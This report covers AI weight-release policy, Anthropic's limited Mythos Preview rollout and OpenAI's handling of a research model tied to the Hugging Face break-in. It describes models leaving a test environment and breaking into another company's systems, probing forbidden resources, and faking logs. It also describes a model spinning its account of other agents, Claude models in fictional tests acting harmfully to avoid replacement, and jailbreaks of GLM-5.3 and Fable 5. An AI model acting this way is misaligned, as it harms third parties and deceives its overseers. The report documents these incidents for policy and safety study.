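Researchers are looking for lasting protections in the weights themselves. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Removing the material more thoroughly might work better. Another approach is to make a model resist retraining. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a recent preprint that found that no current method withstands every attack.

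### Does a small marginal risk justify publication?

The marginal-risk argument is that publishing a model does little harm if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. It corrects a mistake in some early research. A study from MIT looked at what language models could tell people about biological weapons but did not compare the answers with what was already on the internet. Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out that RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found no significant advantage for people who used the models. In 2024 a team organised by researchers at Princeton and Stanford found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones or ordinary tools did (Princeton Engineering, 2024).

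The result depends heavily on which models gpt-oss is compared with. The version of o3 without refusals was useful for judging how capable gpt-oss was, but the public could not use that version, so gpt-oss's lower score doesn't show that attackers already had the same help. The comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence, and gpt-oss was somewhat ahead of them in biology.

Even the public version of a closed model is a poor comparison for an open-weight model, because attackers who use the closed model risk detection. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk helped limit attackers' use of the best closed models. Saxe considers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, the first widely adopted open-weight model that could work through long tasks on its own. Attackers could run it without exposing their methods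 and targets to anyone. An open-weight model can therefore pose different risks from a closed model with the same test scores.

A further objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a "moving target". Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, the danger threshold is 60, and developers publish any model that scores no more than three points above the existing best. Seven releases could then raise the best score to 61, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

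Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed ceiling would stop the process if all developers observed it. If only one does, it may give up the benefits of publishing while the others go past the ceiling. Its restraint achieves more if rivals are learning from its published models than if they would have reached the same level alone.

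The baseline has risen quickly since gpt-oss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### The open-weight debate of 2026

The dispute became much more public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), urging the government to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026).

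Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones, since developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepted that these would have to be global and include China. He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation.

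Amodei's proposal would apply the same tests to open and closed models, but the consequences of failing would differ. The developer of a closed model could add stronger filters and try again. Unless researchers find safeguards that withstand retraining, the developer of an open-weight model could only make it less capable or keep the weights private. For the most dangerous models, mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, though the ban would be based on evidence about each model.

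The signatories of the July letter accepted that developers can't control weights after releasing them. Their best argument was that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, had just used an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers. They also argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

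Amodei replied that broad access might help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The balance is more even in computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. But a flaw may take minutes to exploit and months to repair, so defenders benefit most if they get the model first.

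An attacker who wants a dangerous ability in an openly released model will keep the old version when a repaired one comes out. Such abilities therefore don't fit the comparison that supporters of open release often make with open-source software such as Linux, whose many users find and fix its faults. The comparison works for faults that harm the user, who then has a reason to install the repair.

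Other supporters of open models worry about who would benefit from restrictions. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warn that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but argued that restrictions would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Restrictions could still delay less capable attackers, who would gain more from a model's help.

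The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default, and restricting them only if the risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome measure would not reduce it. That rule is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but it is harder to defend for weights, because proof of serious harm may emerge only after publication, when restrictions can no longer remove the model from circulation.

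These arguments soon applied to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by mid-September the weights were public. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to vetted partners in April, had scored 83.1 percent.

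Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

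Huyen's objection to the GPT-2 delay also applies here, since a comparable model became public within about five months. But Anthropic's partners had used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A delay of a few months can therefore be worthwhile if defenders have early access and fix what they find.

Many experts now favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a version for American companies. They would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation, and in return would receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the United States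 to develop safer open-weight models rather than leave open-weight development to China. Either plan could give users a safer alternative, but attackers could still choose the least protected model.

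## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: access for selected partners only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release publicly, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. About 50 organisations got access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic could point to thousands of flaws in real software and to working attacks, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared harms that nobody had yet seen.

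### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in part of the Firefox 147 browser. Mozilla had fixed these flaws in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

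According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. The result is therefore a little less dramatic than it looks, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. They put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising, and another copy checked the reports. The model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent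 of them.

One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

Developing exploits with the model took little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks concerned them most and was a main reason for limiting access. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, so models from other developers who pursue those improvements will probably gain it too.

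Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulated networks lacked many of the defences of real ones. The model failed on a simulated industrial system and could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

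### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners. They are the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own systems or on open-source software.

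Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic could therefore have released the model immediately, or decided to release it later, without breaking the policy.

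### Why withholding might help defenders

Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the program's owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A developer that gives defenders the model first can therefore reduce the number of flaws left when attackers get a similar model.

Carlini and colleagues compare AI models that find vulnerabilities to the first fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random data to make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, which they did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, but were more worried about the period before then. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unrepaired, and a public release would have let anyone use it to search for them.

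This argument depends on defenders making repairs faster than rival developers catch up. It also depends on keeping the model away from attackers in the meantime, which proved difficult.

### What limited access left exposed

Restricting the model to vetted organisations removed most potential attackers, but Anthropic put few limits on what the remaining users could do. It monitored for clearly prohibited work, such as making computer worms, and for work with both good and bad uses, such as developing exploits. It blocked neither, because defenders needed those abilities. A dishonest employee at a partner company could have used the model's full hacking skill until somebody noticed. Anthropic kept its filters against help with biological weapons.

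Limiting access to selected partners did not make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic judged its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including its security controls against theft, to be at least as strong as its earlier ASL-3 measures. Those earlier measures were not meant to stop a state that targeted the company. Partners could also use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so there may have been more copies of the weights to guard. Announcing that the model could outperform nearly all human hackers probably made the weights more attractive to spies.

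Each partner and supplier also added a way for access to leak. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

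Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report that a group had accessed the model through a supplier's systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic had no indication that the activity went beyond those systems, and the group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Nobody reported a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access by securing its servers. But the group still had access two weeks after the launch. Monitors designed to detect hacking may not have flagged its use of the model for other purposes.

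David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, called the leak "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. That goes beyond the evidence, although a state would have been much better equipped to get in than a group of hobbyists.

This risk grows quickly with the number of organisations. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 200, it is about 87 percent. To keep the total at 39 percent with 200 organisations, Anthropic would have to reduce each one's chance to about 0.25 percent. When Anthropic enlarged the programme in June, new partners had to meet its security requirements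 before they got access.

Anthropic's own staff also kept using the model, so withholding it from the public did not reduce the risk of it misbehaving inside the company. Staff had access to an early version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

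### From 50 partners to a public version

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They are in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

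A week later Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking lifted, was available to Glasswing partners. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

| From | Model | Who may use it | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more announced in June | Monitoring without blocking |
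| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Blocking lifted |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security teams that qualify for one of three access tiers | Less blocking for approved teams |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Less blocking for approved security teams |

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a distillation attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that staff could spot attacks spread over many requests.

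In a programme that paid for universal jailbreaks, outside researchers searched for more than 1,000 hours and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it said that its own safeguards were now strong enough. It may have finished its tests that week, but outsiders had little time to examine the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had judged all existing safeguards inadequate.

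Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either form of the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both forms for everyone.

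Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce".

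Defenders who had switched to Mythos 5 also lost access to it in the shutdown. The government approved restoring access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but other partners had to wait longer.

Anthropic then promised government evaluators more time with its most capable models before release. It also proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A shared scale might prevent another dispute over whether a particular jailbreak justifies a shutdown.

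In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original price. Companies can also benefit from a Mythos model indirectly. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, which human experts must approve.

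### Whether defenders got enough time

Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than repairing them. Besides the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that its partners had found, Anthropic described its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave these results for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Number |
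|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them across all severity levels, or about 6 percent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix.

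Even if all 75 repairs had come in the six and a half weeks after the launch, maintainers would have repaired fewer than 12 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need about two years to repair the other 455 reported flaws and the 827 that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported. The true pace was probably faster. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thought maintainers had quietly made some repairs that it had not counted.

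Companies that could search and fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Limited access therefore seems to have helped most when the same organisation had the model and controlled the software. Users still have to install the patches, and Mythos Preview can turn a known flaw into an exploit before they have done so.

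Rivals caught up faster than Anthropic expected, at least on one measure. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. By mid-September, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym. In that test, a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, so the score doesn't measure the ability that had worried Anthropic most, building complete attacks.

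Closed models also came close to Mythos. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent, though each company used different tasks. In the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 became public, well-staffed companies had enough time to fix many of their worst flaws, but there was probably too little time to fix much of the open-source software they also use.

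### Marketing, proof and power

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic certainly gained from the attention, and the credits introduced large companies to an expensive product, but it also gave up sales to everyone else for two months. Whether the danger was real is a more important question than what Anthropic's motives were.

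The critics are partly right, because much useful defensive work didn't need the withheld model. Anthropic accepts that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, and customers of its Claude Security service used one, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacks is stronger. It includes the Firefox test and an outside evaluation, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

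Schneier on Security also objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to "trust us" about the details. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic released cryptographic hashes of some findings instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, readers can check it against the code to confirm that nobody has altered it. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding in April, but until the document is published, readers can't tell whether the finding is serious. METR, the research group Epoch AI and government bodies also tested the model before the announcement, but Anthropic still decided who got access.

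That decision gave the company power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, got Mythos Preview before many of their competitors. Smaller organisations that run vulnerable software had to wait, even though they may be least able to cope with AI-assisted attacks.

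Anthropic chose partners whose protection would also protect many other people. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

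## OpenAI's research model of July 2026: switched off, encrypted and kept

In July 2026 two OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. OpenAI switched the research model off, encrypted its weights and barred its own researchers from using it. The company did not announce deleting the weights, and its later statements indicate that it kept them.

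### From lock-down to restricted storage

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the break-in. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and running of the model and of models derived from it. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said of the research model that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

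OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed "available copies" from the places where researchers had kept them. It then began rekeying the checkpoints, which means replacing the keys that decrypt them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published on 26 August, describes this as quarantining the weights.

On 29 July, six days after the lock-down, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family, one that had seen little use, and shut it down. A developer can evidently lose track of a copy even on its own machines. If OpenAI had decided on 23 July to delete the family, it would probably have missed that checkpoint and believed the deletion was complete.

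OpenAI kept selling the other model involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 percent on Sol. OpenAI's reason for keeping Sol on the market was that customers use it with safeguards that were switched off or reduced in the test. Cost may also have mattered. The research model earned nothing and only a small number of staff used it, so locking it away was far cheaper than withdrawing a commercial product.

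### Whether the weights still exist

The weights almost certainly still existed on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the restricted storage. The main reason for doubt is a remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to journalists in the corridors of Congress around the end of July. A reporter's notes of what he said, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, include the line "rogue model has been deactivated permanently".

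The notes are a paraphrase, so Altman may not have used those words. Even if he did, a company can permanently deactivate a model and still keep the file. OpenAI described the stored checkpoints about a month later, so Altman probably did not mean that the company had already destroyed them. The technical report also lists conditions for re-enabling models, including a restricted environment, monitoring and review, but OpenAI did not say whether the research model could ever meet them. OpenAI could reverse the deactivation as long as it has the weights and the key, so "permanently" is best read as a statement of intent.

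It is less clear who can reach the weights. METR's investigators could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. But somebody at OpenAI must still have authority over the file, because rekeying an encrypted checkpoint requires access to the keys. OpenAI has not said who has this authority, how many people do, or whether one person can unlock the weights alone. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is.

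### What the key does

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a long random number. AES-256, a widely used standard, uses a 32-byte key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many for anyone to try. Anyone with the right key can turn the file back into working weights within hours.

Large organisations usually use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use the key without revealing it. Staff have permission to use the master key through the device but don't have a copy of it. The company can log each use or withdraw the permission.

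Having two keys also makes rekeying quick. Suppose that 40 researchers had permission to decrypt a model. The company can create a new master key, use it to re-encrypt the small data key and give permission to only three people, without re-encrypting the terabytes of weights. However, a researcher who had saved the data key could still decrypt the file. To prevent that, the company has to create a new data key, re-encrypt the weights and remove the old encrypted copies. OpenAI did not specify which kind of rekeying it had begun. Neither kind protects a copy that somebody has already decrypted and taken.

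### Splitting the key among several people

A person who controls the key alone can steal the model or lose it. Cutting the key into pieces is a poor solution because each holder learns part of the key and the loss of any one piece makes the file unreadable.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it:

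| Holder | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 13 |
| Carla | 3 | 16 |

Two points determine a line, so Anna and Carla can together work out that y rises by 6 as x rises by 2. The slope is therefore 3, and the line crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. Anna alone knows only one point on the line, and lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three people, the company uses a curve that three points determine, and so on for larger groups.

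Requiring more people to agree lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that each holder has a 5 percent chance per year of losing their share and a 5 percent chance of letting a thief have it, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that the key is lost | Yearly chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
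| Any three of five holders | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five holders | 23% | Less than 0.0001% |

Requiring three of five holders makes both theft and loss about 40 times less likely than with a single holder. Requiring all five almost rules out theft, but the company would probably lose the model within a few years.

In practice the holders are not independent. If all five work for OpenAI, the same executive can tell three of them to unlock the model, and the same spy can approach them all. Having some holders outside the company would be a stronger check. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already needs at least three of seven trusted outsiders to attend a ceremony before it can use the key that authenticates the system's top level.

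Splitting a key also protects it only until the holders combine their shares. If they do this on an ordinary computer, an intruder on that computer can copy the whole key. Holders can avoid this by authorising a hardware security module to use the key instead, or by each using their share to do part of the decryption, so that the full key never exists in one place.

### Destroying the key

The encrypted file is useless without the key, so destroying every copy of the key amounts to deleting the weights, even if the file remains on hundreds of disks. The US standards agency NIST accepts this as a way to erase storage devices, provided the owner encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it and destroys every copy of the key.

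This makes deletion much easier. Instead of tracking down every backup of the weights, a company that has encrypted them all with one data key has to find only the copies of that 32-byte key, or the hardware that protects them. The search has to be just as thorough, though, because a forgotten backup of the key would make it possible to restore the model.

Destroying the encryption key affects only encrypted copies. OpenAI tightened access to the research model's checkpoints after the incident, so any older unencrypted copy left on a research machine would still be readable. Destroying the key also would not affect models derived from the original. METR noted that its investigation did not cover whether the research model might have contributed to commercial models indirectly, for example by writing training data for them.

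Nobody can prove that every copy of a key is gone. Witnesses can watch a security module erase the key, and the module can produce a signed log of the erasure. This is good evidence if the key never left the module. If staff ever exported it for a backup, outsiders have to take the company's word that staff destroyed the backup too.

While the key exists, storage carries three risks. A thief can copy the encrypted file now and wait for a chance to bribe the key holders, or for researchers to find a weakness in the encryption or in how the company applied it. Each time the company decrypts the model for a test, it exposes the weights again. The company may also change its mind about using the model, especially if a competitor gets ahead or new managers take over. However, an encrypted model cannot act on its own, and the earlier comparison of deletion and storage showed that good isolation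 greatly weakens the case for deletion.

### Evidence and the duty to preserve it

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly said why it kept the weights, but it had good reasons to keep them. The most immediate was that outsiders would probably want evidence.

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. US Senator Blumenthal later wrote to Altman that breaking into other companies could be a federal crime (Blumenthal, 2026). In the United States, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic information to keep it from the other side, a judge may tell the jury to assume that the information was unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

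These rules don't clearly require a company to keep a model's weights. Logs of the models' actions would be enough to settle most questions about who broke into what. The weights matter more if the dispute is about what OpenAI should have foreseen. Its lawyers might argue that the behaviour was a freak result of one faulty test, and the other side might want to run the model again to see how often it happens. A company that had deleted the weights could not settle the point, and its motives for deleting them would look suspicious.

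On 10 August, more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter asking it to publish the logs and identify each model by name and version (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI still used the same versions internally for other purposes, and how it had classified their capabilities. The letter does not have the legal force of a subpoena, but deleting the model during the inquiry would have been hard to defend.

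### What investigators can learn only from the weights

METR's investigation shows that researchers can learn a lot without the model. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They used these to reconstruct how the agents had worked together and why many had joined in.

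The records had flaws that the weights might have helped with. METR estimated that in about 7 percent of the records, agents had faked some of the entries showing which commands they had run. The faked entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. There was also far too much material for people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the incident and sometimes described the other agents' conduct too generously.

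METR believes that investigators of such incidents need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce what they did, The Decoder reported. Investigators could not do this with OpenAI's model. With the weights, investigators can repeat a task many times and check whether changing one instruction makes the behaviour disappear, while a record shows only what the model did once.

The weights alone would not be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, because behaviour also depends on the model's instructions, the software it can reach, the time it is given and what other agents are doing. OpenAI rebuilt or removed parts of the research systems involved, for good security reasons. A developer that wants to keep useful evidence therefore has to save the test environment along with the model.

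OpenAI had an obvious reason to refuse METR access, because running the model again would have meant trusting the defences of a company whose systems the model had just defeated. But an investigator could still learn a great deal by running it on a single machine with no network connection, in a guarded room. OpenAI also removed some information about the model's training from METR's report as a trade secret, and limited the team to 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning for the same reason. Commercial secrecy may therefore restrict outside study even after the safety problem is solved.

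Blumenthal asked OpenAI on 9 September whether it had denied the investigators any information and why it had supplied data for only a limited period. METR gave a more favourable account, writing that OpenAI twice invited METR's team back and provided more data after the team pointed out gaps. Because the weights were preserved, a later investigation with more time or legal powers could do work that METR could not.

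### Using a dangerous model to build better tests

A model known to have misbehaved is also useful for checking safety tests. If the research model passes a test, the test has missed something. Without such an example, a developer can't easily tell whether a new model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems outside its task. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. It is unclear which model OpenAI used for that comparison. If it was not the research model, nobody outside the company knows whether the same precautions would have restrained the model that did most of the damage.

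OpenAI did other useful work from saved records alone. It ran its current monitoring system over the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that, during one stage of training, the research model had increasingly probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use.

OpenAI's researchers could extend that second finding using the checkpoints, or saved versions, kept from the whole model family. In principle, they could test earlier and later checkpoints to find out when the tendency became serious, then retrain from an early one with different rewards to see whether the tendency still appears. This work belongs in an isolated facility because it would involve running and training a dangerous model.

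These benefits shrink over time as investigators finish their work, courts close cases, and newer models provide better examples. A developer could set a date to review whether to keep the weights and, if it decides not to, have the key holders destroy their shares in front of witnesses. OpenAI has published no such timetable for its research model.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic went much further by committing to keep its released models and those in significant internal use. The commitment doesn't cover a model that researchers shut down during early testing. OpenAI's research model would be a borderline case under the same rule because it had few users.

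Anthropic gave several reasons, including some users' attachment to particular models, researchers' wish to compare old models with new ones, and safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they were given no acceptable way to object. If a model's training leads it to act as though it has something to lose, a credible promise not to erase it might weaken its motive to resist. This is plausible but hard to test, because a model may not believe the promise.

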